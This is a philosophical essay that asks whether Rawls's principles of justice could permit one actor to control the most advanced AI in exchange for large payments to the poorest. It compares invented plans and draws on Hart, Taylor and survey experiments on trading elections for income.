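# Rawls's Principles of Justice and Concentrated Control of AI

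## Rawls's two principles and the arrangement to be judged

John Rawls (1921–2002) was an American political philosopher. His theory, justice as fairness, provides principles for judging a society's basic structure, meaning the main political, economic and social institutions that determine people's rights and prospects in life. Those principles bear on whether it would be just for a single company, state, small group or person to control the most advanced AI if this made the worst off richer than any other arrangement would.

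Rawls's theory seems to give reasons both for and against concentrated control of AI. His difference principle allows social and economic inequalities that work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, and a generous controller (whoever has the final say over the most advanced AI) appears to meet that condition. But Rawls also held that everyone must have the same basic liberties, including political ones, and that wealth must not decide who has political influence. A controller whom nobody can vote out or overrule is hard to reconcile with either requirement. Rawls ranked these demands rather than leaving people to weigh them case by case, and whether his theory permits such a controller depends heavily on that ranking.

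Rawls first set out the theory at length in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He corrected and restated it in *Justice as Fairness* (2001), which gives his final wording of the principles.

### The original position and the primary goods

Rawls wanted principles that free and equal citizens could agree on, but in real negotiations the rich, the talented and the powerful get better terms. His solution is a thought experiment called the original position, in which representatives of citizens choose the principles for their society's basic structure. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not the social position, race, sex, natural talents, or religious and moral outlook of the people they represent. Rawls called these limits on information the veil of ignorance. A representative who might be acting for anybody has no way to tilt the rules toward the owners of an AI company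 or toward people who live on its payments.

In an early review, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took up the question of why an agreement that nobody has ever made should bind anyone. Rawls answers that the agreement's force does not depend on anyone's consent, because the original position models convictions that people already hold about what makes an agreement fair and which reasons should not count in an argument about justice. Most people think, for example, that being rich is no reason for others to accept rules that favor the rich, so the representatives do not know who is rich. Someone who rejects these convictions, however, has little reason to care what the representatives would choose.

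In Rawls's sketch, the representatives start from equal shares, since nobody behind the veil can expect more or has reason to accept less. They would then allow inequalities of income and authority that improve everyone's position. Because they start from equality, the people who gain least from an inequality have something like a veto over it, which leads to the difference principle. The representatives would not trade away the basic liberties for such gains, because they care most about protecting people's freedom to form and revise their own aims.

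Equal shares of what, though? Happiness will not do as the measure, and neither will success by the standards of some religion or philosophy, because citizens disagree about what a good life is. Rawls instead lists primary goods, which citizens need whatever their aims:

- the basic rights and liberties, such as freedom of thought and liberty of conscience
- freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, with a range of opportunities to choose from
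- the powers that go with offices and positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that people normally need in order to have a sense of their own worth

An observer can check a person's share of each of the five primary goods, for example by looking at whether she has the vote, which jobs are open to her and what she can expect to earn. Even the last good on the list, the social bases of self-respect, concerns public facts, such as whether citizens have equal rights, rather than how anyone feels. Income and wealth are only one of the five, so someone who receives large transfers (money, services or shares that the controller or the state passes on from AI-produced wealth) may still have too little of the other four.

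### The two principles and their order

In close paraphrase, the final version in §13 of the later book runs:

1. Everyone has an equal and "indefeasible" claim to a set of basic liberties. The set must be fully adequate, identical for each person, and such that all can hold it together.
2. Social and economic inequalities must meet two conditions. They must go with offices and positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and they must be "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society".

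"Indefeasible" means that nobody can cancel the claim. Rawls lists the basic liberties as political liberty, freedom of speech, thought, conscience and association, the integrity of the person, personal property, and the protections of the rule of law. He had earlier written of the "most extensive" system of liberties, but changed this after criticism from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. He also made clear that only the listed liberties have priority, not liberty as such. A controller therefore cannot defend sole ownership of an AI system by appealing to freedom in general. The list doesn't support that defense either, because Rawls deliberately left out the right to own means of production and unrestricted freedom of contract.

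Rawls gives the political liberties (to vote, to hold office and to take part in political life) an extra guarantee, which he calls their fair value. Beyond equal legal rights, it requires that equally able and motivated citizens have roughly equal chances of shaping policy and winning office, however rich or poor they are. This guarantee is part of the first principle and has the same priority.

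Fair equality of opportunity likewise requires more than a ban on discrimination: two people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects of reaching a position, whatever class they come from. Rawls thought this would require equal educational opportunities regardless of family income, and laws that prevent concentrations of property large enough to bring political domination.

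The difference principle comes last. To apply it, we find the group with the lowest lifetime expectations under each possible arrangement, then choose the arrangement where the lowest expectations are highest. Rawls identifies the group by social position, not by name.

The order, then, is equal basic liberties with fair value, fair equality of opportunity, and the difference principle. Rawls calls such an order lexical, after the way a dictionary sorts words: the second letter of a word matters only once the first letter has done its work. An earlier principle must be satisfied before a later one counts, so no gain under the later can offset a loss under the earlier. A short formula makes the structure plain. Let F be the set of arrangements that satisfy the first principle and fair equality of opportunity, and let E(g, a) be the expectations of group g under arrangement a. The just arrangement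 is the one that solves

maximize, over every a in F, the minimum over all groups g of E(g, a).

The difference principle requires maximizing the minimum. The principles ranked before it alone impose the restriction to F, and they exclude any arrangement outside F, no matter how high its minimum.

In an example close to the AI case, Rawls says a government may not deny a group the political liberties on the ground that the group might use them to block policies needed for growth and efficiency. His ranking applies only under reasonably favorable conditions, in which a society could establish the basic liberties effectively if it had the will. A society does not have to be rich to meet this condition.

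### Three invented plans

The AI company OpenAI has already suggested a way to share AI wealth. Its policy ideas, released on April 6, 2026, included a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens, according to passages quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI calls these ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

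Senator Bernie Sanders went further on June 18, 2026, when he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares into a public fund. His Senate office put the fund's estimated value at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A 5% yearly dividend on that sum would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Others have suggested smaller or vaguer schemes. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers reported talks about a government shareholding in OpenAI, and British member of Parliament Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

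These proposals treat control differently. Under the Sanders bill, a commission of seven, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the public's voting shares to block company decisions that hurt Americans. OpenAI's fund, as Gardels quotes the plan, gives citizens a stake and a return. The plan also warns against a future in which a few people control AI and benefit from it, but a payment from the fund would not give citizens a vote on what the company does. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was "not enthusiastic" about his bill, and that AI executives dislike the idea that the public could say no to their projects. This is one side's account of a private meeting, but the public's ability to refuse a project is where a plan to share power can differ from a plan to share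 money.

The hard case for Rawls's theory arises when people get the most money by giving up power. The three hypothetical plans below, with invented incomes, isolate this case.

| Invented plan | Who controls the most advanced AI | What others can do about it | Yearly income per person in the poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several private developers | Rely on ordinary law | $40,000 |
| B | One controller, who pays transfers | Nothing: the controller decides without appeal | $100,000 |
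| C | One project | The public can remove its heads | $85,000 |

This comparison applies only the difference principle, treats the poorest fifth as the least advantaged under each plan, and uses income to represent all the primary goods. The minimums under the three plans are $40,000, $100,000 and $85,000, so Plan B ranks first. It would still rank first if its minimum were $85,001. The result would be the same whether the controller kept a comfortable salary or most of the world's wealth, and the lack of any means of appeal doesn't affect it either.

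Huang and Manning, in *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth*, doubt that a controller like this would go on paying. They argue that by the time such payments become necessary, the people who control the AI economy may be powerful enough to escape the taxes that fund the payments, while everyone else is too weak to make them pay. They prefer Rawls's own property-owning democracy, in which ownership of productive assets is widespread from the start. Their doubt is serious for any real controller, but the example assumes the money arrives every year, because an objection that works only when the controller breaks his promises would leave the original question unanswered.

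Rawls's reply to critics of the difference principle also applies to anyone who would choose Plan B for its $100,000 alone. The critics complained that the principle places no limit on inequality, provided the people at the bottom gain. Rawls answered that they were reading it in isolation. Fair value and fair equality of opportunity also have large effects on who owns what, and the difference principle makes sense only in a setting they have already shaped. If Plan B fails on liberty or opportunity, its income figure is irrelevant, and Plan C beats Plan A by $45,000 if both of them pass. But a handful of very rich developers might dominate politics under Plan A, and the power to remove a project's heads might be worth little in practice under Plan C, so neither plan is certain to pass.

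### Whether money can make up for lost liberty

Rawls also described a view on which Plan B might be acceptable as it stands. His "general conception" of justice, stated in §11 of the 1971 book, requires equal shares of liberty, opportunity, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect, unless an unequal distribution of some or all of them is to everyone's advantage. None of these goods outranks another, so people may give up some liberty if the economic gains make up for it. Rawls's example is of people who seem willing to give up certain political rights in return for significant economic benefits, which also describes Plan B.

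On the general conception, the choice between Plans B and C depends on how much money political liberty is worth to the poorest fifth. The benchmark is an equal division of all the primary goods, and many plans might improve on it for everybody, so the conception does not single one out. But the two plans can still be compared from the position of the poorest fifth, who would receive $15,000 a year more under B. If the political liberty they would have under C is worth less than that to them, B is better for them, and if it is worth more, C is. Anyone who can put a monetary value on the loss of that liberty will prefer B once the transfers are large enough, and advanced AI might make them very large.

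Under the ranked principles, if Plan B denies people equal political liberty, it fails whether it pays $100,000 or $10 million. The dispute therefore depends on whether the ranked principles or the general conception applies. Rawls treats the ranked principles as a special case of the general conception, suited to societies that are able to secure the basic liberties. He concedes that the ranking looks extreme at first and that it is an approximation which surely fails in some circumstances. A defender of Plan B can try to show that an AI transition is one of them. Even then, people could not freely trade liberty for income, because under unfavorable conditions Rawls permits limits on basic liberties only when they are necessary to prepare for a time when everyone can enjoy them. Alternatively, the defender can accept the ranking and deny that Plan B violates it, since people might vote,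 speak and worship as before and lack only control over the AI.

In Rawls's order, the tests that each plan has to face are these:

1. Does everyone have the same basic liberties, including the political liberties?
2. Do equally able and motivated citizens have roughly equal chances of political influence and office, whatever their wealth or class?
3. Do equally able and motivated people have roughly equal chances of reaching other positions, including those that control advanced AI, whatever class they come from?
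4. Among the plans that pass so far, which gives the least advantaged the best expectations of primary goods over a whole life?

The incomes in the table count only at the fourth.

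## What kind of power control over AI is, and whether the principles apply to it

A controller of AI can hold several kinds of power, and Rawls's tests apply to them differently. In §11 of *A Theory of Justice*, the second principle covers income and wealth as well as the design of organizations in which some people have authority over others. Higher incomes for the least advantaged can therefore help to justify a manager's authority over staff, but not a ruler's authority over people who have no say. Whether Plan B is just depends partly on which of these powers its controller has.

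### Three powers that one company can hold

Public authority is the power to make, apply or enforce rules that people cannot opt out of. Companies can acquire part of it by selling software to the state. US courts have used COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that it was more likely to overestimate the risk for black defendants and to underestimate it for white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the program was fair by a different measure. *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems* (Westerstrand, 2025) points out that a company rather than a democratic institution had decided what fairness meant in court. Judges still passed the sentences, so Northpointe had only a share of the court's authority, but someone who controlled an AI that decided cases itself would have far more. The first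 principle governs this kind of power because it guarantees equal political liberties and the rule of law.

Those who control AI can influence politics without giving anyone orders. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, imagines an evenly divided electorate in which someone can shift each voter's choice by a fraction of a percent. With 10 million voters and two parties, adding 0.2 percentage points to everyone's chance of backing one party would change the expected margin by 40,000 votes, though hardly any voter would notice. Companies can also lobby lawmakers directly. Westerstrand cites a campaign group's finding that lobbying by large technology companies rose significantly toward the end of the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Rawls's guarantee of the fair value of the political liberties applies to this sort of influence.

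The third power is authority inside an economic organization, such as deciding which models to train, whom to hire and what the staff work on. AI can extend this authority, for example when an employer uses language software to check employees' messages for rule violations. The second principle applies to this kind of power.

Suppose the controller in Plan B is a company. Its models decide who qualifies for public housing, its assistant answers voters' questions about candidates, and its chief executive directs 10,000 employees. The executive's authority over the employees might be just if anyone with the talent could have got the job and the poorest gain from the way the company is run. That defense doesn't justify the company's power over housing decisions or the answers voters receive, even if the company uses the same model for all three.

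A decision that a chief executive may consider simply part of running a business can settle a public question. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities wanted phones to help trace infections. Google and Apple chose a design that protected privacy by keeping the data decentralized, so it could not add to manual contact tracing. Lazar objects that the companies lacked the authority to balance privacy against public health for everyone, whether or not they struck the right balance. It therefore seems better to classify a power by whom it affects and how much control it gives over their lives than by its holder's legal status.

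Lazar also asks why we shouldn't simply use AI to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, which is roughly the case for Plan B. He answers that one person's power over others raises objections from freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, even when that person uses it well. He says good results might outweigh those objections, but only proper procedures and proper authority can fully resolve them. Rawls's ranking is stricter where basic liberties are at stake, because it doesn't let social or economic gains outweigh them.

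### Whether the controller has a right to keep the AI

Rawls's basic liberties include a right to personal property but not a right to own means of production. In §32 of *Justice as Fairness*, he explains that people need some material independence, and the self-respect that goes with it, to develop a sense of justice and pursue their own idea of a good life. Owning means of production isn't necessary for this. A home or a laptop would count as personal property, but the chips, data centers and trained models behind the most advanced AI are means of production. A controller may object that the AI is private property and that taking it away would violate a liberty, but that liberty is not among Rawls's basic ones.

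Rawls also rejects the opposite claim, that everyone has a basic right to take part in controlling socially owned means of production. Citizens who want a say over the AI therefore have to appeal to something else, such as their political liberties. Rawls leaves the choice between private and public ownership to legislation, in light of a society's history and circumstances, provided the basic liberties are secure.

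The controller still has some protection. Rawls accepts a general presumption against legal restrictions, even on liberties that are not basic, and the rule of law forbids arbitrary seizure. To break up the company or buy it out, a government would have to give a reason and act through the law. But the reason could come from any part of the two principles, including the difference principle, and the controller could not defeat that reason by claiming that ownership takes priority.

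### Whether a private developer belongs to the basic structure

Rawls's two principles apply to the basic structure of society. In §4 of *Justice as Fairness* he says they do not apply directly to firms, labor unions, churches or universities, which instead have to respect the limits that just institutions set. For example, a church may excommunicate a heretic but may not burn one. If an AI developer is a firm like any other, the principles do not directly govern how it runs its affairs.

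Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this picture leaves out how institutions now work. He was a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and he describes the basic structure as a composite of "sociotechnical systems", in which people and technology together make up a stable practice. When a court uses a risk score in a bail decision, the score becomes part of how the court distributes benefits and burdens. Gabriel takes two grounds from Rawls for applying principles of justice to such systems:

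- They help to maintain, or to undermine, background justice. Many separate transactions, each fair by itself, can add up to inequalities that leave some people at the mercy of the rich, and institutions have to correct for this. A credit score can make matters worse: the lender charges more to someone whom the score marks as risky, and the higher price makes that person more likely to default.
- They have a profound and pervasive effect on people's chances in life, for instance by determining who gets a loan, a job interview or welfare payments.

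Gabriel concludes that those who deploy AI in these settings owe the public a justification that people with different beliefs could accept, and that a company's private goals are not enough to justify it. His argument covers only certain uses of AI, so it would probably not apply to a developer whose models only made cartoons. The most advanced AI, if used across courts, banks, schools and hiring, would meet both conditions much more clearly than a single scoring program.

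Westerstrand extends the argument from AI systems to the companies that provide them. She thinks these companies should count as institutions of the basic structure and share responsibility for social justice, because their products affect people profoundly, they decide how those products work without democratic scrutiny, and regulation alone cannot keep up. Blanc and Al-Amoudi had already argued, in *Corporate institutions in a weakened welfare state*, that the basic structure should include private companies as the welfare state declines. Their reasoning fits Plan B especially well, because the poorest fifth under that plan depend on the controller for money that a welfare state might otherwise provide.

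Singer (2015), by contrast, holds in *There Is No Rawlsian Theory of Corporate Governance* that the corporation is not part of the basic structure, so Rawls's theory does not cover how to govern one. He considers this a weakness of the theory. According to Westerstrand, Singer would have the institutions of the basic structure regulate business from above, which preserves freedom of association. *Rawlsian Institutionalism and Business Ethics* (2020) argues that much of this debate has mischaracterized the question.

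For the three plans, the dispute matters less than it seems to. Rawls includes the legal forms of property and the organization of the economy in the basic structure. Rules that let one actor hold the most advanced AI without appeal are therefore part of it, whether or not the company is. Singer could accept that Plan B is unjust and that lawmakers should prevent it. What he would deny is that the company itself must follow Rawls's principles in its own decisions. (The philosopher G. A. Cohen attacked the restriction to the basic structure more generally, on the ground that justice also governs personal economic choices.)

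Westerstrand's evidence about lobbying is a good reason to doubt that regulation is enough, but a weaker reason to rely on the companies' sense of duty, because a company powerful enough to weaken a law can also neglect a duty that nobody enforces. To argue that ethical conduct and profit are compatible, she cites, among other things, a Deloitte survey in which 89% of executives agreed that their firms' ethical frameworks support innovation, but those executives were judging their own firms. She recognizes the difficulty when she discusses attempts by AI companies such as Anthropic to consult citizens about their systems, since the company still decides whether to listen. The controller in Plan B could sincerely accept every duty on Westerstrand's list and still be impossible to remove.

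Some critics complain that AI ethics often misapplies Rawls's principles to single decisions, and his text supports them. In §11 of *A Theory of Justice*, he says the principles do not cover how someone should divide goods among needy people he knows. A lending program that always favors the poorest applicant therefore doesn't apply the difference principle, which concerns the lifetime prospects that institutions give to whole social positions. A controller couldn't satisfy Rawls's principles by training the AI to favor the worst-off person in every decision, either. But the question of who controls that AI, and under what rules, is on the scale Rawls had in mind.

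### Whether justice still applies to a controller nobody can resist

There is another reason Rawls's tests might not apply to Plan B. In §22 of *A Theory of Justice*, he sets out the "circumstances of justice", the normal conditions that make human cooperation both possible and necessary. One is moderate scarcity, in which people can gain from working together but not enough to satisfy everyone's demands. Another is that people are similar enough in physical and mental powers that nobody can dominate the rest, and that others acting together can block anyone's plans. People also have different aims, which lead them to make conflicting claims. Without these circumstances, Rawls writes, there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be none for physical courage if nothing threatened life and limb. Abundance from AI could end the scarcity, and a sole controller could end the rough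 equality of power.

Abundance is unlikely to go that far. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that information, design and analysis will become much cheaper, but that land, energy, physical resources and human time will remain limited. Under Plan B, the poorest fifth still have a limited budget of $100,000 a year. Even if every material good were free, only one actor could have the final say over the most advanced AI, and people would still disagree about what it should do. Rawls observes that saints with opposed ideals can conflict as deeply as anyone else, so people would need principles to settle their competing claims even amid abundance.

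The loss of equal power is more serious. David Hume, whose account Rawls largely follows, imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak ever to resist them. He concluded in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that compassion would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would have no duties of justice toward them. On this reading, a controller whose AI can defeat any opposition and do all the work the controller needs has no reason to make an agreement with anyone. The controller would then owe other people nothing as a matter of justice, and the transfers would be charity.

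Even so, this would not show that Plan B is just. If justice no longer applies, neither does the difference principle, so the controller cannot cite Rawls's approval of inequalities that help the least advantaged. The controller can claim only that nobody is in a position to complain of injustice.

Many readers will think that this gets things backward, since justice should protect people from being at someone's mercy. Rawls gives them support in §23, where he denies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice, because people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling claims by force and cunning. The original position also removes bargaining power from the choice of principles. It would be strange if a person could escape those principles by acquiring enough of that power. Rawls's later summary of the circumstances of justice, in §24 of *Justice as Fairness*,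 lists scarcity, the need for cooperation and lasting disagreement about the good life. It does not mention similar powers, though the list may not be meant as complete.

The controller's superiority also differs from that of Hume's imagined humans. A chief executive who controls AI is no stronger or cleverer than before. The advantage comes from the machines, the laws that assign them to the executive, and the people who obey those laws. A society choosing among the three plans is still in the circumstances of justice, and adopting Plan B would mean leaving them. The society can use Rawls's principles to condemn that choice in advance. Once the AI can defend its controller without anyone's help, the result might still be unjust under those principles, but nobody could enforce that judgment.

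Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, examine the same conditions for a different reason. They ask what would follow if AI systems came to have the two capacities that make someone a person in Rawls's political theory: a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They don't think today's systems have these capacities. A system that did could copy itself easily, survive indefinitely and run on computing power and energy, so rough equality and shared dependence on scarce resources might not hold between it and humans. It could cooperate on fair terms but might not need to, in which case the usual argument that cooperation serves everyone's interests might fail.

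Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that justice would still apply, because anyone with the two capacities has valid claims on society's institutions, and changed circumstances affect only what those claims are. The poorest fifth under Plan B have both capacities, so by the same reasoning they keep their claims however powerful the controller becomes. But Rawls's two principles may not apply exactly as he wrote them, because the representatives in the original position assume that the circumstances of justice hold. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suspect that a society of human and artificial persons would need new principles, derived from deeper convictions about fairness, equality and freedom. A world under one irresistible controller would depart less from Rawls's assumptions, because the controller would still be a mortal human being, but Rawls's argument for the two principles would still need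 checking.

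## Why larger payments do not justify unequal political liberty

Under Plan B, no one can appeal the controller's decisions, and how much everyone else loses depends on what those decisions cover. Suppose the controller's AI sets taxes, directs the police and allocates public housing. Elections continue, but no result can change these decisions, so citizens have less political liberty than the controller. A defender of Plan B might admit this but reply that the poorest fifth are very well paid for it, and that the controller can pay them more if $100,000 a year is too little.

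### The exchange that the ranking excludes

In §39 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says that a society may restrict basic liberties only for the sake of liberty. If a restriction applies to everyone, it must strengthen the whole system of liberties that they share. If it leaves some people with less liberty than others, it must be acceptable to those people because it protects their other liberties better, and payment cannot substitute for that protection. The ranked principles therefore forbid trading political rights for economic gains, even though Rawls's general conception allows such trades.

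Rawls explained the rule more fully in his 1981 lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, published in revised form the next year. He gives the basic liberties "absolute weight" against considerations of the public good. Even in wartime, for example, a government may not adopt a discriminatory draft on the ground that it would raise an army with the least harm to society. The rule also holds when the people who lose a liberty receive the benefits themselves. Rawls therefore rejects the exchange in Plan B, even though the poorest fifth get the money in return for their lost political influence and nobody is sacrificing them to enrich someone else.

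Rawls lets a society regulate the liberties so that they fit together. A debate needs rules of order because not everyone can speak at once, and these regulate speech, but a ban on arguing for a particular political doctrine restricts it. The test is whether each liberty keeps what he calls its "central range of application". It is hard to see what remains of that range for the right to vote and hold office under Plan B, because nobody can change the controller's powers or help choose the controller. A controller might compare the plan to an independent central bank, which also makes important decisions without asking the voters, but a legislature can change a central bank's powers, and elected politicians usually help choose its head.

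### Payments ten and a thousand times larger

Assuming the whole $100,000 consists of transfers, a controller who multiplied them by ten would give each person in the poorest fifth $1 million a year, and one who multiplied them by a thousand would give each $100 million. Plan B still fails in both cases, because income counts only in the last of Rawls's tests.

Choosing Plan C, with its $85,000, costs a society more as the rejected payment grows. The society gives up $15,000 a year for each of its poorest members at the original payment, $915,000 at ten times that payment and $99,915,000 at a thousand times. Even the smallest of these sums comes to $60,000 a year for a family of four and about $1 trillion a year for the poorest fifth of a country of 340 million people.

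In return, the poor share with everyone else the power to remove the project's heads. One vote among hundreds of millions almost never decides anything, so a poor person could reasonably ask why she should prefer it to the money. Rawls has to explain why no amount of money would be enough to make up for losing that vote. The importance of liberty does not explain this by itself, since the money is important too.

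### Why political liberty might come first

In his original argument, in §82 of the 1971 edition, Rawls says that people's needs change as a society gets richer. Once they have food, shelter and safety, each further gain in income matters less to them, while their interest in liberty grows because they are better able to use it. Rawls concludes that beyond some point it would be irrational, from the standpoint of the original position, to accept less liberty for more wealth.

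This doesn't follow from the premises as they stand. Suppose the value to a person of a yearly income y is ln y, so that every doubling of income adds the same amount, and suppose the political liberty she has under Plan C is worth a further L on the same scale. She is better off under Plan B when

ln(income under B) > ln(85,000) + L,

that is, when Plan B pays more than 85,000 × e^L dollars. If L is 3, the price of her liberty is about $1.7 million a year, and if L is 5 it is about $12.6 million. Each extra dollar matters less than the one before, yet some sum is always enough. To avoid this, Rawls would have to show that the value of income has a ceiling, and that liberty is worth more than all the income between $85,000 and that ceiling. The idea isn't absurd (what would anyone do with $100 million a year that she couldn't do with $50 million?), but it needs an argument of its own.

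In the revised edition, published in English in 1999, Rawls dropped the argument from the declining significance of income. He had come to think it was mistaken because it puts liberty and income on a single scale, whereas in his view some interests govern the others. He still held that once a society can make the basic liberties effective, the remaining material wants are not compelling enough to make it rational to exchange liberty for income.

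AI abundance strengthens one argument, which Rawls abandoned, more than it strengthens his others. If the poorest fifth already have $85,000 under Plan C, and AI keeps making goods cheaper, another $15,000 will buy little that anyone urgently needs. But abundance also lets a controller keep raising the offer, and the argument gives no good reason to keep refusing as it rises.

Rawls's later argument depends on people's capacities for a sense of justice and for an idea of a good life, which he calls the two moral powers. In his lecture, he says that one way to list the basic liberties is to ask which liberties people need to develop and use these powers over a complete life. §32 of *Justice as Fairness* connects the political liberties and freedom of thought with the sense of justice, because citizens use them to judge their society's institutions and policies. It connects liberty of conscience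 and freedom of association with the idea of a good life.

On this account, a representative in the original position treats political liberty as a condition for using the moral powers, rather than as one more good to enjoy. Money helps people pursue their aims, but they need the moral powers to form those aims, reconsider them, and keep them within limits that are fair to others. The representative will therefore not give up the conditions for using those powers in exchange for any amount of money.

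Plan B would not destroy the moral powers. People could still argue about justice and change their religion or career, but their conclusions about justice could never change the rules on taxes, policing or housing. A single voter in a large democracy is in much the same position, as a critic may point out, but voters together can remove a government.

Rawls also argues in §82 from self-respect, which depends partly on people's public standing. If standing came from income, people would compete for it, and somebody would always be at the bottom. Equal rights can give everyone the same standing, so Rawls makes them the public basis of self-respect. This helps explain why a vote matters to someone who will never decide an election. It also explains why larger transfers don't help justify Plan B, since a recipient of $100 million would still be subject to decisions that only one other person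 may make.

One possible defense of Plan B is that its 340 million citizens are equal to one another, and only the controller stands above them. Rawls worried about groups with an inferior status in the eyes of their fellow citizens, and nobody under Plan B has to feel inferior to a neighbor. Perhaps this equality would be enough to sustain many people's self-respect, as it may have been for some subjects of popular kings. The defense is weaker if the controller's friends, employees or relatives also have influence that others lack, which seems very likely.

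### Hart's objection and the weight of liberty

Hart's objections led Rawls to rework these arguments. In *Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority* (1973), Hart imagines people who get little benefit from certain political rights and would let an authoritarian government rule them if it promised a great advance in prosperity. Rawls's rule forbids this even if everyone wants it. Hart asks why a self-interested person behind the veil of ignorance would agree to such a rule, since she may turn out to be someone who would much rather have had the money. But if she rejects the rule, she may lose rights she treasures. Hart thinks nobody can say which outcome is worse without knowing her temperament, which the veil hides. He suspects Rawls has quietly assumed an ideal of the public-spirited citizen, who counts political activity among the chief goods of life.

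In the lecture, Rawls concedes to Hart that he had not sufficiently explained why the representatives would give the basic liberties priority. He now bases this priority on a liberal conception of citizens as free and equal persons, and says that rational self-interest alone does not support it. This answers the objection, but someone who doesn't share that conception has less reason to accept the priority.

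Rawls also aims to show only that the representatives would prefer his principles to a short list of traditional theories, such as utilitarianism. He says he need not show that they would still choose his principles from a longer list. A longer list could include the theory that Plan B's defender needs, which gives political liberty a very large but finite weight. Suppose this theory lets a gain for the poorest outweigh their political liberty once their income is more than five times what they would otherwise have. Plan B then fails if their income is $100,000 and passes if it is $425,001.

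Rawls has a practical reason for not giving liberty a finite weight against economic gains. He keeps the list of basic liberties short because a longer one would bring back the "indeterminate and unguided balancing problems" that he wanted the ranking to prevent. A finite weight would have the same effect, since there is no obvious reason to set it at five rather than four or forty. A controller whose AI produces more wealth every year would also have good reason to keep asking whether its payments had become large enough to justify unequal political liberty.

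Robert Taylor argues in *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty* (2003) that two of Rawls's arguments in *A Theory of Justice*, including the one from self-respect, share an error. In each, Rawls shows that the basic liberties are a means to something essential, then assumes that this gives them strict priority. But other things, including income, can be means to the same end, so the liberties might deserve great but not absolute weight.

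Taylor keeps the argument that people have a hierarchy of interests and rebuilds it on Immanuel Kant's idea of autonomy. In his version, people's highest interest is in their own rationality, the power to choose and revise their ends for themselves. Satisfying more of their desires cannot make up for losing the conditions of that power. This argument would rule out Plan B however large the payments. However, Taylor concedes that it won't work within *Political Liberalism* (1993), where Rawls looks for principles that citizens can accept without agreeing on a philosophy such as Kant's. A citizen who sees nothing special in autonomy could give political liberty great weight and still think that $100 million a year outweighs it.

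### What people accept in experiments

Political scientists have asked thousands of people a question much like Hart's. They use conjoint experiments, in which respondents choose between invented societies whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, surveyed 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each respondent compared seven pairs of societies, which differed in the respondent's own income, average income, inequality, public health insurance, how people get ahead, and whether the national government was freely elected.

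Free elections made Americans over 50 percentage points more likely to choose a society, and Brazilian and French respondents about 40 points more likely. Adserà and colleagues used respondents' ratings of each society to estimate that making up for the loss of elections would take extra income equal to 168% of the country's average income in Brazil, 219% in the United States and 236% in France. These figures are extrapolations, because the personal incomes offered ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the average.

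*The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adsera, Arenas and Boix, 2026), a later study by the same team, tested a wider range of incomes, from 0.32 to 2.8 times the average, in eight countries and found large differences between them. Elections raised the probability that respondents would choose a society by 49 percentage points in Argentina but by only 9 in China. The price of giving up elections was close to 200% of average income in Argentina and roughly 30% or less in China, India and Singapore. For the United States, the paper gives inconsistent figures, from about 100% to about 300%.

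Both studies put average US income at $6,000 a month, or $72,000 a year. At a price of 100% of that income, a person with $85,000 under Plan C would want about $157,000 to accept Plan B. At 219%, she would want about $243,000. On either American estimate, the average respondent would reject Plan B at $100,000 and accept it at $1 million. The $1 million prediction is shaky because that is about five times the highest income in the 2026 experiment, and extra income hardly affected ratings near the top of the range. The real price could be much higher, and some people might not accept Plan B at any income.

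The 2026 results also bear on Rawls's argument from falling urgency. In most countries, people offered below-average incomes in the experiment would give up elections for another 20–50% of average income, while those offered above-average incomes wanted 50–100%. Adsera and colleagues attribute the difference to extra money mattering less as income rises, a point Rawls also relied on in 1971. But elections had about the same effect on choices at low and high incomes, so the results don't support his further claim that the interest in liberty grows as people become better off. They don't refute it either, because being offered a higher income in a survey is a poor substitute for growing up in a richer society.

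People seem more willing to give up other parts of democracy for wealth than to give up elections. Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025), in *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, asked about 1,000 people each in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States where they would prefer to be born and grow up. Respondents were 4 percentage points less likely to choose a country where they would be richer than most but have no free and fair elections than one where they would be poorer than most but have them. When the choice was instead about courts and legislatures that could restrain the leader, they were 4 points more likely to choose the richer life without them. A controller might therefore meet less resistance by keeping elections and escaping every other check, which is roughly how Plan B works.

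Similarly, in an American experiment by Nisbet and Mortenson, *Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?* (2025), respondents generally preferred countries with the rule of law, political equality and freedom of expression, but economic well-being affected the strength of that preference. Nisbet told Northwestern University (2026) that the results help to explain why "democracy is on the ballot" messages underperformed in the 2024 US election.

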